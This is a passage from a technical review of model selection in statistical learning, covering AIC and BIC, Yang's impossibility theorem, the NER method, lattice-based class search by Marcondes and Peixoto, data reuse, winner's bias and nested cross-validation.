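Both criteria depend on assumptions that cross-validation doesn't need. For example, Arlot and Celisse note that Mallows' C_p, a close relative of AIC for least squares, does worse than it should when the noise variance depends on the inputs. They also warn that penalties of this size fail when the number of classes grows exponentially, as it does when the learner considers every subset of a growing set of variables.

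A larger class can be the better predictor even in large samples. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression classes in which the larger class predicts new data better but improves the likelihood so little that, with a large enough sample, BIC chooses the smaller one almost every time.

### Why no rule can do both

*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) proves that, in a precise sense, no single rule can both find the true class, as BIC does, and predict as reliably as AIC.

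The theorem applies to regression with Gaussian noise and squared error, where the true function belongs to one of the candidate classes. A rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the smallest class containing the true function tends to one as the sample size n grows. A rule's worst-case risk at each n is its highest expected excess risk over all possible values of the true coefficients. With a fixed number of coefficients, the best possible rate for this risk is 1/n. AIC achieves this rate, but no consistent rule can. The theorem also covers procedures that average over classes instead of choosing one.

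Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, explain the proof with a single doubtful coefficient β. A rule includes the variable if the estimate of β is more than c standard errors above zero. A consistent rule must stop including useless variables as the sample size n grows, so c must grow without limit. Now suppose the true β is c/2 standard errors. The rule then almost always leaves the variable out, because including it would require an estimate more than c/2 standard errors too high, which becomes very unlikely as c grows. Leaving the variable out adds β² to the risk. This added risk is of order c²/n, so it grows without limit when multiplied by n. No other rule avoids the problem, because the threshold test has the highest possible chance of detecting a positive β for a given rate of false inclusions.

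The next table quantifies this for one doubtful coefficient of either sign, using the same large-sample approximation. It gives the excess risk relative to that of always including the variable.

| Cases | AIC, worst case | BIC, worst case | True coefficient at BIC's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 2.3 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 4.0 | 2.6 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 2.9 standard errors |
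| 1,000,000 | 1.65 | 7.7 | 3.4 standard errors |

BIC's disadvantage relative to AIC grows only as fast as ln n, while the excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/n. With 10,000 cases and noise variance 1, the worst-case excess risk is about 0.0005 for BIC and 0.0002 for AIC.

Casella and Consonni argue that the theorem relies on pathological cases. The true coefficient has to shrink as the sample grows, at just the right speed to stay below the rule's threshold. If it exceeded the threshold by even a small fixed percentage, the rule would detect it almost every time in large samples. They recommend leaving such sequences of coefficients out when judging selection rules, and show that a rule can then be consistent and also achieve the best rate.

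They are right that no real coefficient shrinks along with the threshold as data accumulate. For any fixed coefficient other than zero, BIC eventually includes the variable, and the problem disappears. But a learner has only one sample, and a coefficient of 2.9 standard errors is plausible in a sample of 10,000. The theorem describes a real loss for that learner, though a small one in absolute terms.

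The result applies to every selection rule, however it uses the data. Cross-validation with a validation share that tends to one, Lei's confidence sets with a level that tends to zero, and a suitably penalised cross-validated risk can all identify the true class, so none of them achieves the best worst-case rate.

Weaker combinations are possible. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) describes an index, computed from the data, that is meant to indicate whether one of the candidate classes contains the true function. The procedure uses BIC if the index indicates that one does, and AIC otherwise. If the index is right, the procedure's risk approaches that of the best class in both situations. This is compatible with Yang's theorem because the true function stays fixed here as the sample grows, whereas in the theorem the worst-case function can change with the sample size.

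### Testing each enlargement

*Model Sorting* (Hajiani and Seyfe, 2026) explicitly aims to find the simplest class that contains a predictor with the lowest risk. Its nested empirical risk method (NER) works on a chain of L classes and measures how much the lowest training loss falls at each step from one class to the next. NER picks the class reached by the last step where the fall exceeds a threshold for what chance would produce. Stopping at the first step that falls short of the threshold could miss the best predictor, because a useless enlargement can come before a useful one. In the house-price chain, for example, adding variable 2 doesn't help, but adding variable 3 does.

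The general theory requires independent cases and classes in which the average losses converge uniformly to the risks, a condition that finite VC dimension guarantees for yes-or-no predictors. If M\* is the K-th of L classes, there is a threshold for which NER finds it with probability at least 1 − (L − K + 1)δ once the sample is large enough. With L = 20, K = 5 and δ = 0.001, this probability is at least 98.4%. The theorem doesn't give the threshold or the required sample size. The proof requires the threshold to be below half the drop in risk at the K-th class, which in a chain is half the risk gap ε\*, so a suitable threshold depends on a quantity the learner doesn't know.

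For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Hajiani and Seyfe do give a threshold. Adding a useless variable lowers the mean squared training error by σ²/n times the square of a standard Gaussian. They therefore require a fall of

$$c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,F^{-1}\!\left(1 - c_1\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where F is the distribution function of such a square, and c and c₁ are constants. The second constant sets how quickly the allowed rate of false inclusions falls, and it must fall for the method to be consistent. Because that rate depends on the units of the outcome, they first rescale the outcome.

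NER is more like a penalty than it sounds. The table shows how large the drop must be, in units of σ²/n, for each rule to accept one more variable, with the two constants and σ² set to 1. The last column is again for the choice between M\* and the four-variable class.

| Rule | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Cases needed to keep the fifth variable half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
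| BIC | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 650 |
| NER | 6.6 | 10.8 | 15.1 | 1,100 |

In this setting, NER resembles a stricter BIC. It makes fewer false inclusions but needs more data to detect a weak effect. Yang's theorem applies to NER because it is consistent.

A sorted version, S-NER, builds the chain one variable at a time. It starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the training loss most, until the best candidate fails the test. Hajiani and Seyfe prove a similar guarantee, with probability at least 1 − Lδ, but "simplest" means simplest along the search path. Suppose the outcome depends on x₁ + x₂, and a third variable is a slightly noisy measurement of that sum. S-NER picks the third variable first, then adds the other two to remove the remaining error, and never drops the third, which it no longer needs. Their regression analysis assumes independent features, which rules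 this example out.

Searching also makes the threshold too lenient. The chi-square calculation assumes the variable was chosen in advance, in which case the median chance drop is about 0.5 in the units of the table, but the largest of 200 chance drops has a median of about 8.5. In their simulations, Hajiani and Seyfe raise the threshold with each added variable and tune its constant by cross-validation. This still lets in too many variables, so they also delete those with small coefficients at the end, and the guarantee doesn't cover this full procedure.

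S-NER did perform well on data from a sparse linear model with independent inputs, the case it was designed for. With 60 cases, 205 variables and five true effects of equal size, it found exactly the right set of variables more often than two recent information criteria. At one noise level, its success rate was at least 7 percent better than that of orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy search, even when the latter was given the correct number of variables. With 50 cases, the advantage was at least 13 percent.

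Hajiani and Seyfe also tested plain NER on 109 collections of time series, using a classifier that computes 9,996 features from each series. They ordered the features by their weights in a first fit and enlarged the class ten features at a time. NER kept 1,933 features on average, and mean accuracy fell only from 85.52% to 85.09%. Two standard feature-ranking methods reached 83.21% and 81.07% with the same number of features. These results don't show that the smaller classes contain a best predictor, because the true risks on these data are unknown. The penalty also didn't replace cross-validation, which was again used to set the constant in the threshold.

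## What changes when the candidate classes overlap?

In a chain, the learner only has to choose how complex a class to use. When classes overlap, it also has to choose between equally complex classes, neither of which contains the other. M\* can then be much smaller than in a chain, but the learner has to compare far more classes, often more than any computer could fit.

### Two kinds of lattice

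The subsets of a set of variables give a lattice of classes, which means that any two classes have a smallest class that contains both and a largest class that lies inside both. For the regressions on variables {1, 2} and {2, 3}, these are the regressions on {1, 2, 3} and on {2}.

Partitions, which are ways of dividing a set into blocks, give another lattice. Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 8 and the output is "yes" or "no". Each partition defines the class of predictors that give the same answer throughout each block. The partition into odd and even numbers gives a class of four predictors: always "yes", always "no", "yes" for odd numbers only, and "yes" for even numbers only. The VC dimension of such a class is the number of blocks in its partition, because its predictors can give every combination of answers to a set of inputs with one from each block. Splitting a block enlarges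 the class, and the partition into eight single numbers gives all 256 possible predictors.

In regression, the learner can instead partition the variables into blocks and require all variables in a block to have the same coefficient. This suits someone who expects many variables to have equal effects but doesn't know which ones. For example, an extra bedroom, bathroom or study might add the same amount to the price of a house.

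Marcondes and Peixoto call a finite list of classes a Learning Space if it meets two conditions:

- The classes together cover H.
- Whenever one class lies strictly inside another, the smaller class has a lower VC dimension.

The first condition holds automatically if H is the union of the classes. The second excludes enlargements that add predictors without adding complexity. Chains of regressions, variable subsets and partitions can all qualify. Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera introduced the idea in *Learning the Hypotheses Space from data* (2020). They wanted a richer structure to search than a single chain.

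*Learning the hypotheses space from data through a U-curve algorithm* points out that, when the inputs take finitely many values, the lattice of partitions contains the lattice of variable subsets. For example, two yes-or-no variables have four combinations of values, which can be partitioned in 15 ways. Four of these partitions correspond to using neither variable, only the first, only the second, or both.

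### What a chain has to get right

Marcondes and Peixoto argue that a chain requires precise prior knowledge, because h\* may lie in a small class of one chain and only in a large class of another. In the house-price example, M\* has three variables when the candidates are all subsets, but seven in the original chain. A random ordering of the variables puts the three useful ones first once in 1,140 times, and on average the last of them comes in about 16th place. A learner who searches all subsets only needs to believe that few variables matter, and doesn't need to know which.

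Longer lists of candidate classes require more validation cases, but under the worst-case guarantees the number grows only slowly. The table uses the Hoeffding bound for a single split to give the number of cases that is enough for a learner to do at most 0.1 worse than the oracle, with 95% confidence.

| List for 20 variables | Number of classes | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| one chain | 21 | 1,350 |
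| all subsets | 1,048,576 | 3,510 |
| all partitions | 51,724,158,235,372 | 7,050 |

The 20-variable example in which five variables matter gives a more realistic estimate, with 1,000 cases and leave-one-out cross-validation. In the chain that lists the useful variables first, the learner over-selects nearly 30% of the time. When it searches all subsets, each of the 15 useless variables has a separate 16% chance of being included, so the learner includes at least one about 92% of the time. In the same large-sample approximation, the expected excess risk is about 0.007 for the chain and 0.014 for all subsets, compared with 0.005 for a learner that knew M\* from the start.

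But the chain performs this well only because its order is right. If the order is random, M\* has 17 or 18 variables on average, and its excess risk is about 0.018 even if the learner identifies it perfectly. Using all subsets does somewhat better than that, so Marcondes and Peixoto's argument holds in this example, but a learner who knows the order does better with the chain.

### Eight inputs and 4,140 partitions

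Marcondes and Peixoto tested the partition lattice on the inputs 1 to 8, all equally likely. The best predictor answers "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even ones, so M\* is the class whose two blocks are the odd and even numbers. The more likely answer has the same probability q at every input, and they varied q from 0.51 to 0.9. Predicting the less likely answer at one input raises the risk by (2q − 1)/8, which is also the risk gap ε\*.

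They drew 1,000 samples for each of seven values of q and five sample sizes from 16 to 256. On each sample they compared ERM over all 256 predictors, which simply takes the majority label at each input, with selection by four-fold cross-validation. They ran the selection once with all 4,140 partitions and once with only the 127 that have exactly two blocks. The results below are for q = 0.7, with the selected class fitted to the same data. (They also tried fitting it to a fresh half of the sample, a choice discussed in "May the same data choose the class and fit the predictor?".)

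| Cases | Excess risk of ERM | Selection, all partitions | Selection, two blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 64 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| 128 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

At this noise level, selecting among all partitions clearly helped only with 16 cases, and it tripled the excess risk with 256. Selecting among only the two-block partitions beat ERM at every sample size. Across all the settings, ERM found the better predictor in at most 8.4% of samples, and selection was strictly better in up to two thirds of the small samples. When q was 0.51, no method learned much. Every average excess risk in these comparisons was between 0.0075 and 0.0097, compared with 0.01 for random guessing.

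The two-block list succeeds even though its classes together contain the same 256 predictors as H and nothing in the list favours odd and even numbers. This is possible because the study used only one of 256 equally hard targets. If every labelling of the eight inputs were equally likely to be the true one, the data at one input would carry no information about the others, and no method could have a lower average risk than ERM, which takes the majority label at each input. Selection's gains on the odd-even target must therefore be offset by losses on other targets.

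If ties are broken at random, the gain extends by symmetry to all 70 labellings with four answers of each kind, so the losses must occur among the other 186. The two-block list therefore favours balanced labellings. That may be sensible in some problems, but the experiment doesn't show that selection beats ERM in general.

This lattice also shows that a small M\* can be of limited help. M\* has at most two blocks, whatever P is, because any yes-or-no predictor divides the inputs into at most two groups. But finding the right two-block class is almost the same task as finding h\*, since all that remains is to decide which block gets which answer.

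Prior knowledge would shorten the list of candidate classes. *Learning the hypotheses space from data through a U-curve algorithm* gives the example of predictors that never switch from "yes" back to "no" as the input increases. Nine of the 256 predictors have this property, and seven two-block partitions cover them all. If the best predictor does have the property, the learner has ruled out most of the wrong predictors before seeing any data.

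### VC dimension and maximal classes

VC theory gives a separate argument for the two-block list. The bound on the probability that cross-validation selects a class with a higher risk than M\* depends on the number of maximal classes, those not contained in any other class on the list, and on their VC dimensions. The classes inside them add nothing to the bound, because a guarantee for every predictor in a class also covers the classes it contains.

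The full partition lattice has a single maximal class, H itself, with VC dimension 8. The two-block list has 127 maximal classes, each with VC dimension 2. With m maximal classes of VC dimension d and a training sample of size N, the main terms that the data have to overcome in the exponent of the bound are

$$\ln m + d\left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{d}\right)$$

For a million training cases, this comes to about 102 for the full lattice and 33 for the two-block list. Having 127 maximal classes instead of one adds 5, but lowering the VC dimension from 8 to 2 subtracts 74.

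As usual, the bounds greatly overstate the number of cases needed. With a risk gap of 0.1 and four folds, they require about 37 million cases for the full lattice and 12 million for the two-block list to guarantee a 95% probability of matching the risk of M\*. In the simulations with the same risk gap, 128 cases were nearly always enough for either list.

At the extreme of this tradeoff, each of the 256 predictors is its own class, so the VC dimension is zero and there are 256 maximal classes. Each class has nothing to fit, so its cross-validated risk is the empirical risk of its one predictor, and cross-validation becomes ERM over H. Splitting H into smaller classes shifts the choice of predictor from fitting to selection, but we still have to choose from all of H.

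### Searching without visiting every class

A computer can easily cross-validate 4,140 classes, but not 52 trillion. For large lattices, the hope is that the learner can skip most of the classes. Along a chain, the estimated risk often falls while the classes are too small and then rises as the estimation error grows, which gives a U-shaped curve. If every chain had this shape, the learner could follow each one only until the estimated risk rose. U-curve algorithms are based on this idea, and researchers first used them to choose subsets of variables. Marcondes and colleagues extended the idea to other lattices, and presented their result as the first rigorous proof that searching only part of a list can find the best class on it.

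*Learning the hypotheses space from data through a U-curve algorithm* defines a strong and a weak version of the U-curve property. The strong version applies to chains of classes that proceed in the smallest possible steps. It requires that any class whose estimated risk is no higher than that of its neighbours on a chain has the lowest estimated risk on the whole chain. The house-price chain usually violates this property because the useless variable 2 comes before the useful variable 3. A learner who stopped at the first rise in estimated risk would end up with a risk of about 9 instead of 4.

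The weak property applies only to classes that do at least as well as all their neighbours in the lattice. Among subsets, the neighbours are the classes with one more or one fewer variable. The class {1} doesn't qualify because its neighbour {1, 3} is better, so the house-price example is no longer a problem.

Other problems violate even the weak property. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when two fair coin flips agree. Neither flip alone helps predict the answer, so the class that ignores both can beat its two neighbours, which use one flip each, even though the class that uses both makes no errors. This particular failure doesn't occur in the partition lattice, because a single split separates the combinations that agree from those that don't.

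The same paper states that the partition lattice over finitely many inputs always has the weak property under 0–1 loss. The statement covers any risk estimate that averages over pairs of training and validation samples, but it is not true of all of them. Here is a counterexample with three inputs and two pairs.

| Pair | Training labels at inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Validation labels at inputs 1, 2 and 3 |
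|---|---|---|
| A | 2 no; 2 no; 3 yes | 1 no; 1 no; 3 no |
| B | 2 no; 3 yes; 2 no | 1 no; 1 yes; 3 no |

For each partition, ERM gives every block its majority label in the training sample. On the ten validation cases, the partition into three single inputs makes 3 errors, while its neighbours, which each merge two of the inputs, make 4, 4 and 7. A search that started from the three single inputs and stopped at the first local minimum would therefore miss the one-block partition, which makes only 1 error. We can't infer from one counterexample how often this happens with ordinary k-fold cross-validation.

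Even when the property holds, a U-curve algorithm may have an enormous number of chains to follow. With hundreds of variables, the learner has to use a search that may not find the class with the lowest estimated risk. The resulting loss is a search error, which resembles the optimisation error that Brown and Ali describe for fitting within a class but arises when choosing between classes.

### Stochastic lattice descent

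For partitions of regression variables, Marcondes and Peixoto use stochastic lattice descent, which generalises the U-curve algorithms. It samples some neighbours instead of checking them all, and it keeps moving after it reaches a local minimum.

1. Start with all the variables in one block, so that they share a single coefficient.
2. Propose splits. Regress the current model's errors on the separate variables within each block, and favour blocks where this regression explains much of the error. Split a chosen block by the signs of the new coefficients, since a positive sign suggests that the shared coefficient is too low for that variable.
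3. Propose merges, favouring pairs of blocks whose fitted coefficients are close.
4. Compute the cross-validated risk of each proposal and move to the best one, even if it is worse than the current partition.
5. Repeat until time runs out, then return the partition with the lowest cross-validated risk found along the way.

The guided splits are essential because there are about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ ways to split a block of 1,000 variables in two. With that many variables, the algorithm samples 32 neighbours at each step, half of them splits and half merges.

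However, the regression that suggests the splits in step 2 uses all the cases in the selection sample, including those that later serve for validation. A split that fits noise in those cases can therefore get a low cross-validated risk. The algorithm keeps the folds separate only when it fits the coefficients.

### A thousand variables in two minutes

Marcondes and Peixoto tested both lattices in four scenarios, using linear regressions with d = 100, 500 or 1,000 independent inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1.

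| Scenario | True coefficients | M\* among subsets | M\* among partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first tenth of the variables, all different; the rest zero | d/10 variables | d/10 + 1 blocks |
| 2 | first tenth, all equal; the rest zero | d/10 variables | 2 blocks |
| 3 | one value for odd-numbered variables, another for even-numbered | all d variables | 2 blocks |
| 4 | all different, none zero | all d variables | d blocks |

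They ran 96 repetitions at each of three noise levels and three sample sizes. To select a class, they ran four-fold cross-validation on half of each sample, then fitted the selected class on the other half. Least squares, the Lasso and ridge regression used both halves, which gave them an advantage. Each lattice search had a 120-second limit. The subset search started with no variables and added or removed one at each step, choosing the change that gave the lowest cross-validated risk.

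The next table gives the average excess risk for 1,000 variables, with 2,010 cases in each half and the lowest noise. For comparison, the second column, calculated from the true coefficients, shows the excess risk of always predicting the mean.

| Scenario | Predicting the mean | Least squares | Lasso | Subset search | Partition search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | **1.1 × 10⁻⁶** | 0.011 | 8.5 | 0.0015 |
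| 2 | 0.0033 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0023 | **6.8 × 10⁻⁸** |
| 3 | 0.042 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.041 | **8.5 × 10⁻⁸** |
| 4 | 111 | **1.1 × 10⁻⁸** | 0.18 | 111 | 0.16 |

The partition search did best where M\* has two blocks. Its excess risk was 16 times lower than that of least squares in scenario 2 and 13 times lower in scenario 3. Marcondes and Peixoto say it was also about 15 times lower than the Lasso's in scenario 2, but the error values in their results table give a factor of about seven.

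In scenario 4, where neither lattice has a small M\*, least squares performed best at every sample size, noise level and number of variables. In the setting shown, the partition search had more than ten million times the excess risk of least squares, because the noise was so low that least squares was almost perfect. The partition search still explained more than 99.8% of the variance in the outcome.

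Scenario 1 tests partly correct knowledge, since 900 of the 1,000 variables have the same coefficient, zero. Marcondes and Peixoto conclude that the partition search still beat least squares with both 500 and 1,000 variables. Their table supports this for most of the 500-variable settings, but with 1,000 variables least squares won every time, by a factor of more than a thousand in the setting shown above.

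### Why the search became the limit

The subset search failed badly with 1,000 variables, and in scenarios 3 and 4 it did barely better than predicting the mean. This was mainly because the search was slow, rather than because it lacked data. Each step compared 1,000 neighbours, which took 4,000 regressions with four folds, so the search completed only about 30 to 45 steps in two minutes. In scenarios 1 and 2, M\* has 100 variables, so the search needs at least 100 steps to reach it. Its excess risk in scenario 2 is about what we would expect from a regression on 30 of the 100 useful variables.

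With 100 variables, the same search worked well. In scenario 1, M\* was only ten steps away, and the search had time for roughly 270 to 330 steps. With 210 cases in each half and the lowest noise, the search's excess risk was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of that of least squares. This was almost as good as knowing M\* in advance and fitting it to one half of the data, which would have given about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

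The partition search needs fewer steps when M\* has two blocks, because one correct split of the starting block is enough. But the search probably kept splitting after that. In scenario 2 with 1,000 variables, M\* would have an excess risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ when fitted to 2,010 cases. The search's excess risk was 14 times as high, roughly that of a regression with 40 free coefficients. This suggests that it often chose a partition that contained h\* but had far too many blocks, which the flaw in how the algorithm proposes splits would explain. Fitting the final coefficients on the other half of the data kept the added risk small.

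### Were the rivals strong enough?

The comparison with the Lasso is less informative than it looks. Marcondes and Peixoto tuned it with the one-standard-error rule, which favours heavier penalties than minimising the cross-validated risk does. In scenario 1 with 1,000 variables, the Lasso's excess risk stayed near 0.011, about 0.1% of the outcome's variance, at every sample size and noise level. By default, the software they used, glmnet, stops reducing the penalty once a fit explains 99.9% of the variance. That would explain why the excess risk didn't fall with more data, since the penalty can't get small enough.

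The study also included no other method that groups coefficients, although the partition lattice supplied the knowledge that they fall into groups. Even a crude grouping method would have been a strong baseline, because in all three scenarios a learner could have found M\* from a single regression, without searching a lattice. In scenario 2 with 1,000 variables, the true coefficients are 0 and 0.01, and at the lowest noise the standard error of a least-squares coefficient is about 0.00006. Anyone who plotted the fitted coefficients would see the two groups and could then refit with one coefficient per group. In the hardest setting with 1,000 variables, the groups are still about 13 standard errors apart. The same is true of the two groups in scenario 3, and of the gap between zero and the smallest useful coefficient in scenario 1.

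With 1,000 variables, even the highest noise level left at least 90% of the variance predictable, which is rare in real data. With 100 variables and the highest noise, the partition search did worse than the Lasso in scenario 2 at every sample size, and worse than plain least squares in scenario 3. The study shows that a well-chosen lattice can help a great deal when M\* is small and easy to reach, but it doesn't show that lattice search beats simpler ways of using the same knowledge.

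Marcondes and Peixoto's guarantees apply to a learner who finds the class with the lowest cross-validated risk on the whole list. With hundreds of variables, neither search is certain to find that class, so the guarantees may not hold for its result. Marcondes and Peixoto describe bounding the distance between that class and the result of stochastic lattice descent, after a given amount of computation, as an open problem.

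## May the same data choose the class and fit the predictor?

In their regression simulations, Marcondes and Peixoto selected a class on one half of the data and fitted it on the other half. Most people cross-validate on all the data and then refit the chosen class on the same data. For prediction, reusing the data is usually fine and often better than splitting it, although the guarantees are harder to prove. But the chosen class's cross-validated risk is too low on average, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the final predictor's risk.

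### Fitting on a fresh sample

Suppose the learner selects a class on one sample and then runs ERM in that class on m fresh cases. For a class fixed in advance, with VC dimension d, write $B_m(d)$ for the VC bound on the probability that the estimation error exceeds ε. Theorem 4.5 of Marcondes and Peixoto extends this bound to the selected class:

$$P\big(L(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) - L(\hat{\mathcal M}) > \varepsilon\big) \le \sum_{\mathcal M} P(\hat{\mathcal M} = \mathcal M)\, B_m\big(d_{VC}(\mathcal M)\big)$$

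The right-hand side is the fixed-class bound averaged over the classes that the learner might select. If the bound is 2% for a small class and 10% for a large one, and the learner selects the small class 80% of the time, the average is 3.6%.

The proof requires only that the fresh cases be independent of the selection. Their distribution is then the same whichever class the learner selected, so the fixed-class bound still applies. This bound doesn't depend on the number of candidate classes. A longer list can make selection less reliable, but that affects the approximation error.

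Splitting the data leaves less for each step, so selection is less accurate and the fitted predictor has a higher expected excess risk. In the 20-variable example, M\*'s expected excess risk is 0.0050 when fitted to 1,000 cases and 0.0101 when fitted to 500. In small samples the increase is more than proportional, from 0.11 with 50 cases to 0.26 with 25.

### What goes wrong when the learner reuses the data

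If the learner uses the same cases to select the class and fit the predictor, then given the class it selected, those cases are no longer independent draws from P, because they have to be cases that would lead to that selection.

The noise example, in which the true mean is 0, shows how large the effect can be. With a large sample, leave-one-out picks the class of all constants only if the sample mean is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which happens 16% of the time. In those samples the fitted constant is unusually far from the true mean, and its expected excess risk is 3.6σ²/n, compared with σ²/n if the learner had fixed the class in advance. If the learner instead fits the constant to a fresh sample of size m, the expected excess risk is σ²/m.

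So reusing the data also has a disadvantage, and which procedure predicts better depends on the problem. The table compares them for 1,000 cases, noise variance 1 and leave-one-out selection. Its values rely on the same large-sample approximation as before and on the assumption that the learner keeps all the useful variables.

| Problem | Select and fit on all 1,000 | Select on 500, fit on the other 500 |
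|---|---|---|
| noise example | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| 20 variables, chain in the right order | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 20 variables, all subsets | 0.014 | 0.015 |

Splitting does better in the noise example because M\* has nothing to estimate, so the only excess risk comes from surplus coefficients that looked useful by chance. In the chain, most of the excess risk comes from estimating the five useful coefficients, and halving the data doubles that part. The figures for all subsets are nearly equal, but they make splitting look better than it is, because the learner drops the fifth variable 21% of the time when it selects on 500 cases and only about 4% of the time when it selects on 1,000. In Marcondes and Peixoto's own simulation with the partition lattice, reuse was slightly better than an even split.

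### Guarantees for reuse

For reuse, Marcondes and Peixoto offer a different bound, Theorem 6.1. With N cases in total,

$$P\big(L(\hat h_{\hat{\mathcal M}}) - L(\hat{\mathcal M}) > \varepsilon\big) \le B_N\big(d_{VC}(\mathcal M^*)\big) + P(\hat{\mathcal M} \ne \mathcal M^*)$$

If the learner selects M\*, the fixed-class bound applies, because M\* depends only on P and the list of classes. If the learner selects any other class, the proof counts the result as a failure, even if the predictor is good.

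Marcondes and Peixoto state that both terms go to zero, but the second need not, because a larger class may tie with M\*. In the noise example, the second term stays near 16% for leave-one-out, so the theorem can never guarantee a small estimation error with probability above about 84%. The actual estimation error still goes to zero, but the bound doesn't show this because it counts a harmless over-selection as a complete failure.

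We can avoid the problem by using a bound that holds for all the candidate classes at once. If the empirical risk of every predictor in every class is within ε/2 of its risk, ERM has an estimation error of at most ε in the selected class, however the learner used the data to select it. For a bounded loss and a finite list of classes with finite VC dimension, the probability that this condition fails goes to zero as the sample grows. The approximation error also goes to zero, because Marcondes and Peixoto's bound on it concerns only which class is selected and so still applies. The excess risk therefore goes to zero even when the learner uses the same data to choose the class and fit the predictor.

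In its simplest form, this argument gives a bound that depends on the largest class on the list, even if the learner selects a small one. Marcondes and Peixoto suggest a compromise in which the bound has one term covering classes up to some VC dimension k and a second term for the probability of selecting a more complex class. The first term is straightforward in a chain, because the class with dimension k contains all the smaller ones. With overlapping classes, it has to cover every class of dimension up to k.

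The bound behind structural risk minimisation does better still, because it holds for a whole chain of classes at once, with a separate margin for each class. If the learner selects and fits a class of VC dimension 5 on the same 10,000 cases, the 95% limit on the estimation error is again 0.31. If the learner instead fits that class on 5,000 fresh cases, the limit is 0.39, so reuse also gives the lower worst-case limit for this chain. For overlapping classes, the margins must also grow with the logarithm of the number of classes.

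### Why the winning score is too low

None of these results makes the winner's score less optimistic. Suppose ten classifiers are each wrong on 30% of new cases, and the learner estimates their error rates from 100 validation cases. Each estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the estimates are independent and roughly Gaussian, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the winner appears to be wrong on only 23% of cases. With two candidates the average gap would be 2.6 points, and with 50 it would be 10.3.

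Candidates scored on the same cases tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the gap. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the gap for ten candidates halves to 3.5 points. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves how large the gap can get, without assuming Gaussian scores. When no two scores are negatively correlated, the expected gap for K candidates is at most (K − 1)/K times the square root of the sum of the scores' variances. For the ten candidates here, that bound is about 13 points.

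They also measured the gap when choosing among eight set-ups of the same language model, which differed in the prompt and in how random the answers were. When all the set-ups shared 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best set-up. When each set-up had its own eight questions, for the same total of 64, the gap was 18.9 points. The choice itself was much less affected, since the selected set-up was on average 0.4 points worse than the best with shared questions and 2.5 points worse with separate ones.

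Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated the problem for gene-expression data, where cases are few and variables are many. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 cases, 20 with each label, and gave each case 6,000 random measurements unrelated to its label, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by minimising the cross-validated error. The minimum averaged 37.8% for one and 41.7% for the other, and in more than a fifth of the datasets it was over 20 percentage points below the true error.

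Any step that uses the labels to shape the predictor can cause this bias if it happens outside the cross-validation loop. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which researchers picked the most promising genes using all the data and cross-validated only the remaining steps. The estimated error could then be close to zero even on pure noise.

### Nested cross-validation and test sets

The remedy is to treat selection as part of the learning procedure and to cross-validate the whole procedure. This is nested cross-validation:

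1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. On the remaining cases, run ordinary cross-validation over all the classes and select one.
3. Fit the selected class to those remaining cases, and score the fitted predictor on the outer fold.
4. Do the same for every outer fold and average the scores.

To get the final predictor, the learner runs the selection once more on all the data. The outer average estimates the risk of the whole procedure rather than of any one class, because different outer folds may well select different classes. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone had already defined the method under the name "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

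*RobustModelMaker* (2026) explains that the number of fits is the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of candidates. For the chain of 21 regressions with five folds at each level, the inner searches take 525 regressions, whereas a single level of five folds would take 105.

In Varma and Simon's experiment on pure noise, the classifier's winning score averaged 37.8% error, but nested cross-validation gave it an average error of 54.2%. The true error on pure noise is 50% however many cases the classifier learns from, so the extra 4.2 points can't come from training on 39 cases instead of 40, which is Varma and Simon's explanation. A more likely cause is the outer leave-one-out loop, which can tilt the classifier towards the wrong answer when the labels are evenly split, as it does with the majority learner.

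Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the bias on 13 standard datasets with 140 to 1,300 training cases. They tuned a flexible classifier once on all the data or separately within each fold. Tuning once made the error look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and by at most 0.32 points on eleven of them. This bias is much smaller than the one Varma and Simon found, as we would expect with more data, but it can still change a comparison. A common shortcut on these datasets was to tune on only the first five ready-made splits and use the median settings on all of them. Evaluated this way, one classifier appeared significantly better than two rivals that Cawley and Talbot had tuned properly. When they tuned all three properly, they found no significant difference.

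They also found that minimising a cross-validated score too thoroughly can make the predictor itself worse. They adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error on each of 1,000 simulated samples of 64 cases. That error kept falling, but after about 30 to 40 steps the average error on new data began to rise. The learner was fitting its settings to noise in the scores, just as ERM can fit coefficients to noise in the labels.

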